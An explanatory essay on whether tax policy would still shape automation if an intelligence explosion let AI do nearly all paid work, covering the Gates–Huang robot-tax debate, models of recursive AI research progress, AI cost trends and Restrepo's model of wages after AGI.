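# Would Taxes Still Matter If an Intelligence Explosion Made Human Labour Uncompetitive?

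## The argument that taxes stop mattering

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI), which would happen if AI systems did the research that improves AI. Some people who work on AI think it could lead to machines that do nearly every kind of paid work faster and more cheaply than people. Governments raise much of their money from taxes on wages, so this prospect has started a debate about whether to tax the machines, and for what purpose. One position is that the tax code would hardly matter, because machines would be so cheap that firms would automate under any tax a government might realistically adopt. People would keep only the work that law, preference or politics reserved for them.

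The debate reached a wide public in August 2026, when Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, published an essay calling for a tax on robots and on AI tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. He had already called for a robot tax in 2017. Morris (2017), in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*, quotes his example of a factory worker who does $50,000 of work and pays tax on the income. Gates thought a robot that does the same work should be taxed "at a similar level". In *Guest essay*, an abridged reprint of the 2026 essay, he wrote that an employer pays payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually write off a robot at once as a business expense, so the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". He expects a tax to slow the move away from human labour "a little" and to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net.

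Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed within days. *'I'm in favor of taxes,' says Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (Pringle, 2026) reports a television interview in which he said that more productive companies "hire more people", because most companies want to grow and higher profits let them invest in growth. He expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys. He also said he was in favour of taxes and "perfectly fine" with proposals to tax the ultra-wealthy more. The two men therefore disagree more about how AI will affect employment than about whether to tax the rich.

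Huang's argument depends on two conditions. The first, which he acknowledges, is that people keep finding new things to do. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario* (2025) that if humanity had no new ideas and today's work were all that ever needed doing, higher productivity would mean fewer workers. The second is that people are the cheaper or better way to carry out the new ideas. This was true in the past because machines could not do the new jobs that growth created. Gates challenges the second condition, arguing that the move from farms to offices took generations and ended in jobs that required human cognition, for which AI can substitute. An ambitious firm with capable enough machines would still grow, but it might do so by buying more machines instead of hiring people.

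### What a firm compares

Economists divide the inputs to production into labour, which is the work people do, and capital, which is the lasting things used to produce other things, such as buildings, machines, software and data centres. The labour share is the fraction of national income paid for labour rather than capital. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel finds that the labour share in the United States has averaged 69 percent of net income (income after subtracting taxes and the wearing out of equipment) and is close to that average now.

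A firm that needs a task done compares the full cost of having a person do it with the full cost of having a machine do it equally well. The cost of using a person includes wages, benefits and the employer's payroll tax. The cost of using a machine includes its purchase or rental price, power, upkeep, any human supervision and any tax on the machine.

Gates's example is a $20-an-hour worker who loses a job to a $10-an-hour robot. American employers and employees each generally pay 7.65 percent of wages in FICA, the US payroll tax for Social Security and Medicare, according to TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (2026). On a $20 wage, the employer spends $21.53 and the worker takes home $18.47 before income tax. The $3.06 difference is a tax wedge, the gap that taxes create between what an employer pays for a worker or machine and what the worker or owner receives.

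It is less clear that this wedge pushes firms towards robots. Michel, a tax specialist at the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that economists generally think workers bear the employer's half too, through lower pay. If so, abolishing payroll tax would mostly raise take-home pay and barely change the cost of employing someone. Where pay cannot fall, for example at a legal minimum wage, the tax does make workers more expensive to employ.

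Letting firms deduct the full cost of equipment immediately does not by itself favour machines over workers. A firm pays tax on its profit, so every dollar of cost that it deducts lowers its tax bill, by 21 cents at the US corporate rate. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group, sees a tilt towards automation because a company can generally deduct a $500,000 machine immediately, while a company that pays a worker $500,000 over ten years deducts those wages over ten years (ITEP 2026). The timing does differ, but the second company also *pays* the wages over ten years. In both cases the firm gets 21 cents back on each dollar in the year in which it spends the dollar. The older American rule, which made firms spread the deduction for a machine over several years, put machines at a disadvantage, and Muresianu notes in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* that it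 still applies to most long-lived assets.

Gates's contrast thus combines a tax that firms pay only on people with a deduction that they get for both people and machines. But a firm that borrows to buy robots can also deduct the interest, and Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* reports a proposal by the accounting professor Bret Bogenschneider to phase out that interest deduction for investments in AI or robots. Estimates of the tax code's overall tilt towards machines range from large to almost zero.

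### The argument in four premises

The case that none of this will matter for long goes as follows.

1. AI, together with robots, becomes able to do nearly every task that people now do for pay.
2. The cost of using AI for those tasks falls far below any wage that people would accept or could live on.
3. Competition punishes firms that go on using people where machines are cheaper.
4. Any plausible tax is small beside the cost gap, which is the cost of having a person do a task divided by the cost of having AI do it equally well.

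Therefore automation proceeds whatever the design of the tax, and people keep only reserved jobs, meaning jobs that law or social decision keeps for people even though a machine could do them. (Gates wants governments to create a class of such jobs.)

Some writers assume the claims about ability and cost to see what follows. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on artificial general intelligence, supposes that human work loses nearly all its market value across the vast majority of paid tasks, because AI does them better, faster or more cheaply. Gates is more cautious about timing, and expects robots to start competing with people on some physical tasks by the end of the decade. But he also says the cost gap would widen quickly once AI does a job with almost no errors, because nobody would need to supervise it and the firm would save the supervisor's wage as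 well.

Gates (2026) also relies on the competition premise in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*. He writes that when one company automates and uses the savings to cut its prices, its competitors come under great pressure to follow, and if established firms hold back, start-ups will not. This is a good reason to doubt that a kind-hearted employer could protect its staff for long, but a weaker reason to doubt that taxes would matter. A tax on machines falls on every firm in the market, including the one that automated first, so it changes whether workers or machines are cheaper for all of them. Competition defeats the tax only when a rival can avoid it. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni raises this problem with a token tax in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, arguing that the tax would fall on whoever uses an American provider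 and that each dollar of it would make a Chinese model look cheaper.

The argument then depends mostly on the size of the tax. In an interview that TechSpot reported in October 2026, Gates described defining a "unit of labor" and charging the same payroll tax on it whether a person or a robot does the work. Suppose the government taxed the $10 robot at the full $3.06 it now collects on the worker's hour. The robot would cost $13.06 an hour, and the worker would still cost $21.53. In this example the worker costs only about twice as much as the robot before the tax, while the argument supposes a far larger gap.

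A government could set the rate at several thousand percent, which would act much like a ban. The fourth premise excludes this with the word "plausible", so it is partly a political prediction that voters will not give up that much cheap output and that governments will not handicap their own firms if other countries don't impose similar taxes. Gates does not accept that society has no choice. In the same interview, he said the lower cost of an AI "doesn't mean society has to do that".

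Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, of the automation start-up Mechanize, take nearly the opposite view. They write in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that AI agents that fully substitute for human labour "will inevitably be created", and that the only real choice is whether to hasten their arrival or wait for others to do it. But their claim is about invention, and the argument that taxes stop mattering also requires countries to adopt the technology. A country can tax or forbid a machine invented elsewhere, though it would lose something by doing so.

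### Whether, how soon, and for whom

People who say that taxation will or will not matter may have any of three questions in mind.

A tax affects whether automation happens if it leads a firm to keep a person permanently in a job where it would otherwise have bought the machine. If the four premises hold, no plausible tax does so. The older economic case against robot taxes assumes that they would slow automation, and that this would be harmful. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, recalls that Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University, warned in 2017 that such taxes would dissuade firms from investing in robots, which would lower growth, and would also reduce hiring wherever robots help workers do their jobs. Someone who thinks a tax would be futile cannot also make this objection, at least not to the same tax in the same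 period.

While the cost of a machine is falling, a tax on it delays the day it becomes cheaper than the worker, and the faster the cost falls, the shorter the delay. According to Stanford's AI Index, which Etzioni cites, the price of running AI at the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. At that pace the price halved roughly every three months, so a tax that doubled it would have delayed buyers by about three months. These figures cover only one level of ability in one kind of software. Robots contain motors and metal and will probably get cheaper more slowly, so the same tax would cause a longer delay.

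In a 2017 interview reprinted by the World Economic Forum (2017), Gates said that governments should be willing to raise the tax "and even slow down the speed" of automation. He wanted the delay because the people who need time most, such as an accounting worker whom a bot replaces, have the least of it. He could accept every premise above and still want the tax if he thought a short delay would do more good than harm.

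When a machine takes over a job, the money that paid the wage goes to the machine's owner, to the company that supplies the AI, or to customers through lower prices. Taxes on profits, investment income or wealth help determine how much of it reaches everybody else. Nothing in the four premises counts against these taxes. The fourth supports them, because if a tax is too small to change what firms do, they will keep using the machines and pay it, and the government will collect the money with little loss of output. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* makes the related point that a tax on windfall profits would leave the investment behind a true windfall intact, although such windfalls are hard to capture in today's tax system.

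The argument is weakest on location, because a firm that will automate under any tax may still choose where to run its machines. Michel expects that very high American taxes would push AI development offshore. Economists quoted by Transformer disagree about how much capital would leave high-tax countries. Spencer Bastani thinks governments would have to act together to raise capital taxes by much, and doubts that they will. Bogenschneider replies that high-tax countries already hold most of the world's economic activity.

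Much of the current dispute is about this question of income, even when people talk about robots. Michel thinks existing taxes on corporate profits and capital income would already capture any exceptional gains from AI. ITEP's options include heavier taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations, and a publicly owned fund that would hold stock in AI companies. Huang rejects Gates's tax but does not object to taxing fortunes.

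### A scenario that has not arrived

Muresianu, senior policy analyst at the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours low rates and broad tax bases, accepts that AI might disrupt work on an unprecedented scale but thinks it misguided to design policy now as if that were imminent. He writes that "science fiction is not a sound basis for tax reform". He points to an unemployment rate of 4.4 percent and thinks the case that AI is the main cause of slower entry-level hiring is weak. Bunn and Muresianu (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, add that the United States saw about 63 million hires in 2025 and as many departures, so one can infer little from layoff announcements alone.

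Later figures are slightly less reassuring. Etzioni cites an August 2026 update from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, in which employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed work, up from 15 percent a year earlier. The researchers saw no widespread displacement across the economy.

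All this evidence bears on whether the argument's premises are true yet. We can check whether its conclusion follows from them before we know if they will come true, and there is a practical reason to do so early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, warns that change would by default come too fast for long deliberation and slow trial and error. Xavier Oberson, a professor of tax law in Geneva, told Transformer that a tax on AI would take many years because it would need a global approach, so the study should start now. If enough people still have work and nobody needs the tax, he said, that would be "fine". His argument supports studying such a tax but doesn't commit anyone to enacting one.

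The Tax Foundation's own advice needs the same study. Muresianu recommends reforms that he considers sound whichever AI scenario emerges, including replacing part of the income tax with a value-added tax, which is a tax on consumption. Nobody can know whether these reforms would work in the extreme scenario without analysing that scenario. He also expects faster growth to bring in more revenue, citing the fact that labour's share of net income has stayed around 70 percent since 1940. That share would fall if the four premises came true.

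## How an intelligence explosion could let AI do nearly every task

Even without an intelligence explosion, ordinary progress might enable AI and robots to do nearly every paid task over a few decades. An intelligence explosion could bring that change within a few years or less, leaving governments little time to respond.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

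Whether AI improvements would lead to an intelligence explosion depends on how much each one helps with the next. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. In such a pile, the number k is roughly how many new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The Chicago pile reached a k of 1.0006 in December 1942, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. If all the neutrons had been released without delay, the same k would have doubled the count every tenth of a second.

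Yudkowsky uses k to sort the positions people hold, without arguing that minds behave like uranium. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which the easy discoveries run out so quickly that millions of machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann get only slightly more done than one. If k is a little above 1, growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the world's thinking, and people have some chance to react. Only a k well above 1 produces the explosion, so Good's machine could exist and improve itself, and the process could still fizzle.

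### The feedback loop

AI companies make progress by using more compute and by improving their software, which includes training methods, data and model design. Eth and Davidson consider what would happen if AI took over all software research while the amount of hardware stayed the same (*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). They leave out extra hardware because it depends on factories, which would slow the process.

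Suppose a company has AI that can replace every researcher it employs. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagine 30 AI systems for each person, each thinking 30 times as fast. These systems find, say, a training method that needs half as much compute. The company uses it to build its next model, and the same chips now support twice as much research because they can run more copies or cleverer ones. Those copies then look for the next improvement. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

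The number r measures the balance between these two forces. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. To double efficiency, the company has to multiply its total research by 2^(1/r), so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But each doubling also makes the AI researchers' own software twice as efficient, so they do research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

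If r is 1.2, this factor is about 0.89 and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, it is about 1.35 and progress slows. The table uses a first doubling time of one month, which is roughly what Davidson and Houlden's middle estimates imply. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand, which equals three years of recent progress in software and hardware combined.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
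|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 1,500 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | about 4½ years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 6 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | about 2½ months |

The formula assumes that twice as much AI labour does twice as much useful research. In practice, researchers get in each other's way, and extra researchers run short of compute for their experiments. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by multiplying the exponent by another number, p. If p is one half and r is 1.2, each doubling takes 94 percent as long as the one before, rather than 89 percent. Progress still speeds up only if r is above 1.

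r also cannot stay constant forever. If it stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine months, which is absurd. Davidson and Houlden therefore lower r with each doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling, which they guess is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the effort that went into it. Eth and Davidson measure efficiency by how much less compute a system needs to perform equally well. OpenAI found, for example, that image-recognition software in 2017 needed one eighteenth of the compute it had needed in 2012, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Eth and Davidson measure effort by the number of human researchers in the field, and conclude that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would put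 r above 1.

The number of researchers is a poor measure of research effort, because researchers also had more chips for experiments over time. Davidson and Houlden adjust for this, and for the fact that AI researchers would become smarter as well as more numerous. Their median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The two papers' results are not independent, because both rely heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024 at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

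In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) get a figure of almost exactly 1. They compare an estimate that the efficiency of AI training algorithms has tripled each year with estimates that research staff and experimental compute have each also roughly tripled. They describe their calibration as very rough.

The evidence puts r close to the threshold that determines whether progress speeds up, and as the table shows, a small error in r makes a large difference to the outcome. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60 percent chance that progress would speed up after AI takes over the research. They also give about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten would. These figures assume that nobody pauses to check what the AI has built. They say they "don't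 put much faith in the specific numbers".

### How good AI is at AI research

Those estimates start from the day AI can do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also consider whether the loop can already sustain itself while AI does only part of the work. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In past data, making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient corresponds to a gain of about 6.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 6.5 points raise research effort about 2.7-fold, or roughly 15 percent per point.

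The actual productivity gain per point seems to be smaller. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. In a company survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, and even a fourfold gain would be only 9 percent per point. They also say that the gain per point has been rising.

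*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides more direct evidence on one part of research, the choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 AI models eight open-ended problems of the kind AI companies work on, such as selecting training data for a language model. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI coder, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Twenty-four human experts also took part, with at least two trying each problem under the same limits. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

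On the seven of eight problems it did not refuse, the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that standard, though the 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident about the trend. They find the efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. This matters for the loop because choosing experiments twice as well helps about as much as running them on a chip twice as fast.

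Their other results are less dramatic. The quality of the final answers, ignoring the compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and has not accelerated. They classified 540 of the models' submissions and searched about 1,600 experiments from the best runs, but found no component that was new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the short budget may explain this as much as any weakness of AI does.

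The problems also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot that helps pick apples. It starts from several researchers' observation that the agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit.

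TasteVal does not cover the choice of which problems to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something close to this in *TASTE* by having models judge 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing and an estimated 77 percent for another researcher.

Some forecasters expect AI to be able to build its own successors soon. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that every part of research judgement improves as fast as the part they measured. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its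 own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts concern research done on computers, and AI might take much longer to automate nursing or plumbing.

### What could hold it back

The most serious doubt about the loop is whether there would be enough compute. AI researchers would still have to run experiments, and without more chips they would have to test a thousand times as many ideas on the same hardware. How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by looking at how AI companies responded to the relative prices of researchers and chips, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the result inconclusive. Training each new model can also take months. Eth and Davidson answer that the same efficiency gains would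 shorten both experiments and training runs.

Jaffe and Sherburn apply their trend to the model of Cunningham and colleagues and find that progress would probably sustain itself if AI ran the whole laboratory. If a third of the research budget still went to people, progress would sustain itself only under favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending.

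A slow step, which economists call a weak link, can also hold back the rest of a process. Suppose training a model requires two steps that each use 50 units of compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so the whole process is not quite twice as efficient, and no further improvement to that step can take it past double. Cunningham and colleagues use this arithmetic to show how AI progress could surge and then stall until AI also speeds up the slow step.

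The same arithmetic applies outside the laboratory. Even if an AI designs a drug in an afternoon, testing it in patients still takes time. Work with physical materials is likely to be a bottleneck in general. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that by 2030 the physical parts of scientific research will probably have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts. Robots face the same difficulty, since someone has to build them and they have to work in kitchens and on building sites as well as in simulations.

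The abilities that drive the loop also differ from those that most jobs require. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop needs only "narrow" abilities, such as making an algorithm run faster, where a computer can check each attempt quickly. AI's progress in these could accelerate while it improved much more slowly at work with vague goals and slow feedback. That would be an intelligence explosion of a kind, but the premise that AI can do nearly every task would still be false.

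That gap might not last. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, expect that abundant machine intelligence, used across the whole economy, could also greatly speed up technological progress outside AI, presumably including robotics. Greater output would also pay for more chips and data, though Cunningham and colleagues expect these larger feedback loops to run more slowly. None of the bottlenecks is certain to hold. In a 2026 note for the AI evaluation group METR, two of these researchers write that the evidence for the bottlenecks is not "overwhelming" and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

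### Being able, being cheaper and being in use

When people say AI "can do" a job, they often conflate three claims: that AI is able to do the tasks, that it costs less than a person would, and that employers use it for them.

TasteVal gives evidence about AI's ability and cost. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chip rental, while a human expert's attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary. TasteVal doesn't show whether companies use AI in place of experts, since an AI company could read those figures and still keep all its researchers.

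*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Over about three years, the cost of reaching a given score with the cheapest capable model fell by 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question.

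The fall is fastest when a level of ability is new, at 66 percent a quarter, and slows to 32 percent a quarter two years later. Other measurements vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of yearly falls of about 3-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 24-fold on another.

However, a benchmark score is not the same as finished work. The Portuguese technology site Pplware, in *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, reports the study's own caveats that companies may train models specifically for the tests and that real customers save less because they don't keep switching to the cheapest model. An employer also pays for failed attempts and for the person who checks the result, and these costs may not fall 13-fold a year.

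AI might also gain some abilities only by using so much compute that a person would be cheaper. So far, this does not seem to explain most of the improvement. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that leaving out models whose costs exceeded various limits barely changed the rate of improvement, with a doubling time of around three months. Redwood warns, however, that AI may succeed disproportionately on the tasks that are cheap for it.

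People use AI for far less than its abilities and cost would allow. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Adoption takes time because firms have to reorganise work around a new tool, and regulators and customers have to accept it. Local opposition can also block data centres, and it ended at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. If compute is the main limit on AI progress, these cancellations slow AI research as well as use.

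## When human labour becomes uncompetitive

The argument's second premise is that AI will do nearly every task for far less than any wage people would accept or could live on. A common reply is that people would still have work even if machines were better at everything. This reply relies on comparative advantage, which economists since David Ricardo have used to explain why a rich country gains by trading with a poor one that is worse at making everything.

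### Being worse at everything

A producer, whether a person or a machine, has an absolute advantage over another in a task if it gets more of the task done in an hour. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less of something else to do the task than the other would.

Suppose that in an hour, an AI system running on a rented machine can either test 100 pieces of software or translate 20 pages, while a person can either test one piece of software or translate two pages.

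| | Tests per hour | Pages per hour | Tests given up for each page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine has the absolute advantage in both tasks. But it could run five tests in the time it takes to translate a page, while a person could run only half a test in the time they take to translate one. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in translation.

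Now suppose that ten machine-hours and 100 hours of human work are available, and that customers want 200 pages translated. If the machines do all the translation, it takes them all ten hours and they run no tests. If people translate the pages, the machines can run 1,000 tests. Each hour of human translation therefore lets the machines run ten more tests, and their owner gains by paying any hourly wage below the value of those ten tests. A person testing software without the machines would complete one test an hour.

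The economist Noah Smith applies this reasoning to AI in his Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In his example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour's appointment, and a human doctor produces $200. The same compute would produce $2,000 if the AI did electrical engineering instead, so the human sees the patient, although the AI is five times as good at it. Smith thinks people could keep well-paid jobs in this way for as long as something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Compute is such a limit, because human brains and muscles don't use any.

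### The most an employer will pay

Comparative advantage ensures that people have something useful to do, but it does not guarantee any particular wage. In the translation example, six minutes of machine time replaces an hour of human work. Unless the law or the customer requires a person, no employer will pay more for that hour than the six minutes cost. If the machine rents for $500 an hour, the wage can be at most $50 an hour. The table shows how this limit falls as the machine gets cheaper.

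| Rent for a machine-hour | Compute cost of matching an hour of human work | Most a person can earn in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $50 | $400 |
| $20 | $2 | $16 |
| 20 cents | 2 cents | 16 cents |

The person translates just as well in the last row as in the first, and still has the comparative advantage in translation. The ceiling would fall by the same amount if the rent stayed at $500 and better software let the machine translate 2,500 times as many pages.

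The doctor in Smith's example also can't charge more than it would cost to replace her with AI. The AI produces five times as much value in an appointment as she does, so matching her takes a fifth of the compute it uses for an appointment. That fifth would earn $400 in engineering, so hiring her at $200 is cheaper. If AI did so much engineering that the compute for a whole appointment earned only $500 there, the most she could charge would fall from $400 to $100.

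The cost would fall from $50 to 2 cents in about three years at the 13-fold yearly decline that Roodman and Bye measured on benchmarks, or in about seven years if it fell threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* cites estimates that token prices for a given performance fall between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, and some of these are faster still.

Those prices apply only to tasks that AI can already do. The Decoder describes a 2026 test in which METR gave six AI models a problem from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People were still cheaper for this work. METR estimated that human contributors put in about 16 hours, worth about $2,500, for every one percent they cut from the training time, though it called the figure very uncertain. Each AI model could spend up to $10,000, but the models made only small contributions.

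If the ceiling on wages keeps falling, people eventually can't live on what they earn. Korinek (2020), in *Taxation and the Vanishing Labor Market in the Age of AI*, calls human labour "redundant" when the extra output from one more worker is worth less than the food, shelter and medicine the worker needs to survive. For example, labour is redundant if a person needs at least 1,500 kilocalories a day and even the most educated people can earn only enough to buy 500. Jobs might still exist even then. Korinek mentions the suggestion that people could always pose as statues in billionaires' homes, and replies that the pay might not cover their upkeep. Premise 2 is slightly broader than this definition because it also covers wages that people could survive on but would refuse.

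The simplest version of the comparative advantage argument leaves out the cost of keeping a person alive. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Paul Crowley, who asks why anyone would employ him if AI models did everything he does, better and faster, for less than it costs him to eat.

But Korinek's definition compares the value of work with the price of food, and AI might make food cheaper too. If a day's food cost a tenth of a cent, a person could live on 2 cents an hour. So we can't tell from the dollar figures in the table whether workers would be poor.

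### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages in the long run. He assumes that researchers find a way to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the world's compute keeps growing without limit. For physical work, he counts the energy the machines need as well as the compute.

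For each kind of work, Restrepo adds together what people and computers get done:

work done = hours of human work + (compute used ÷ α)

Here α is the amount of compute that matches one hour of human work. In the translation example, α is six minutes of machine time. For a therapist, α could be enormous, since Restrepo supposes that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work that the economy needs more and more of to keep growing. If its amount stays the same while everything else expands, its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, advancing science and keeping order. He called the second kind accessory work in his July 2025 draft and renamed it supplementary work in October. The economy can keep growing without any more of it, and its price stays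 within bounds. Examples include arts and crafts, hospitality, judging and the work of academic economists.

He shows that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. Suppose only people produced energy. Compute would grow while human hours did not, so energy production would fall further and further behind everything else. The price of energy would rise until it became profitable to use compute to produce it.

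Restrepo argues that this is consistent with comparative advantage. Ricardo's example only requires at least one of the two trading partners to specialise, so people and AI need not each keep to their own tasks. When one partner is much larger than the other, it makes both goods and its costs set their prices. If the translation example had a million machine-hours instead of ten, customers would want far more pages than people could translate, so the machines would translate too and a page would sell for exactly five tests.

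If everybody has the same skills, output in the long run is:

Y = A × (Q + c × H) + N

Y is output and Q is total compute. H is the hours people spend on work that AI also does, and c is the compute needed to match one of those hours. A is the extra output from one more unit of compute. N is the output of any accessory work that firms leave entirely to people. In Restrepo's full version, each skill has its own c, set by the task within that skill that takes the most compute to match, because workers with that skill are worth most on that task.

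Before AGI, compute and labour make each other more productive, and a data centre with nobody to direct it produces little. After AGI, the formula adds their contributions together. An hour of work is then worth the compute it saves, so the wage is A × c. Accessory work pays less than this, because firms would otherwise automate it, but it might leave people with lasting jobs.

The table shows the consequences in an economy with 100 hours of human work and no accessory work. Each hour saves ten units of compute, and each unit produces $5 of output.

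| Units of compute | Output | Wage per hour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $50 | 50% |
| 99,000 | $500,000 | $50 | 1% |
| 9,999,000 | $50 million | $50 | 0.01% |

People earn the same $50 an hour throughout, and nearly all the growth goes to the owners of the compute. Restrepo proves that, in general, the labour share tends to zero, and this result gives his paper its title. He writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in an AGI world "we would not be missed".

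### How average wages could rise

Pay can rise even as the labour share shrinks. The average wage is output per worker multiplied by the labour share, so if output per worker rises tenfold while the labour share falls to a fifth of its previous level, the average wage doubles.

Other models also treat the labour share and wages separately. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the effects of AI depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms can swap AI for people. More AI lowers the labour share once this elasticity is above 1, but lowers wages only once it is above about 3. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, find that new technology raises average wages if it makes investment goods, such as machines, cheaper relative to consumer goods. But in the baseline simulation that Marginal Revolution's *A new economic model of AI and automation*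 (2026) summarises, wages rise and then fall as AI pushes people out of thinking jobs and into physical ones.

Restrepo goes further and proves that total wages after AGI would be at least as high as before it. If one percent of workers, with the usual mix of skills, moved to a "no-AGI zone" and worked exactly as people did before, they would produce one percent of the old economy's output. The AGI economy would lose their work, which is worth what it was paying them. Restrepo assumes that a competitive market already arranges production in the most productive way, so the move cannot raise total output. These workers must therefore already earn at least as much as they could produce with the old methods.

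Prices would fall along with wages. Suppose an hour's pay of $50 used to buy goods that took other people an hour to make. If AI can match an hour of anybody's work for 2 cents, competition pushes both the hourly wage and the price of those goods down to 2 cents, so an hour's pay still buys them.

The proof covers only workers' total pay, so some workers could still lose a great deal. Restrepo shows that once AI can do every task that a skill was useful for, the pay of people with that skill falls because they lose the premium for its scarcity. Wages change gradually if a shortage of compute limits automation, and in jumps if firms have plenty of compute and are waiting for new methods.

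Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, thinks the present looks more like the second case, and compares the premium for skills that AI has not mastered with the pay of workers who build data centres. Those workers earn about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32 percent more than other construction workers, though the building boom alone could explain the difference. An intelligence explosion in software could produce either pattern, because it would find new methods faster than factories could add chips but would also reduce the compute each task needs.

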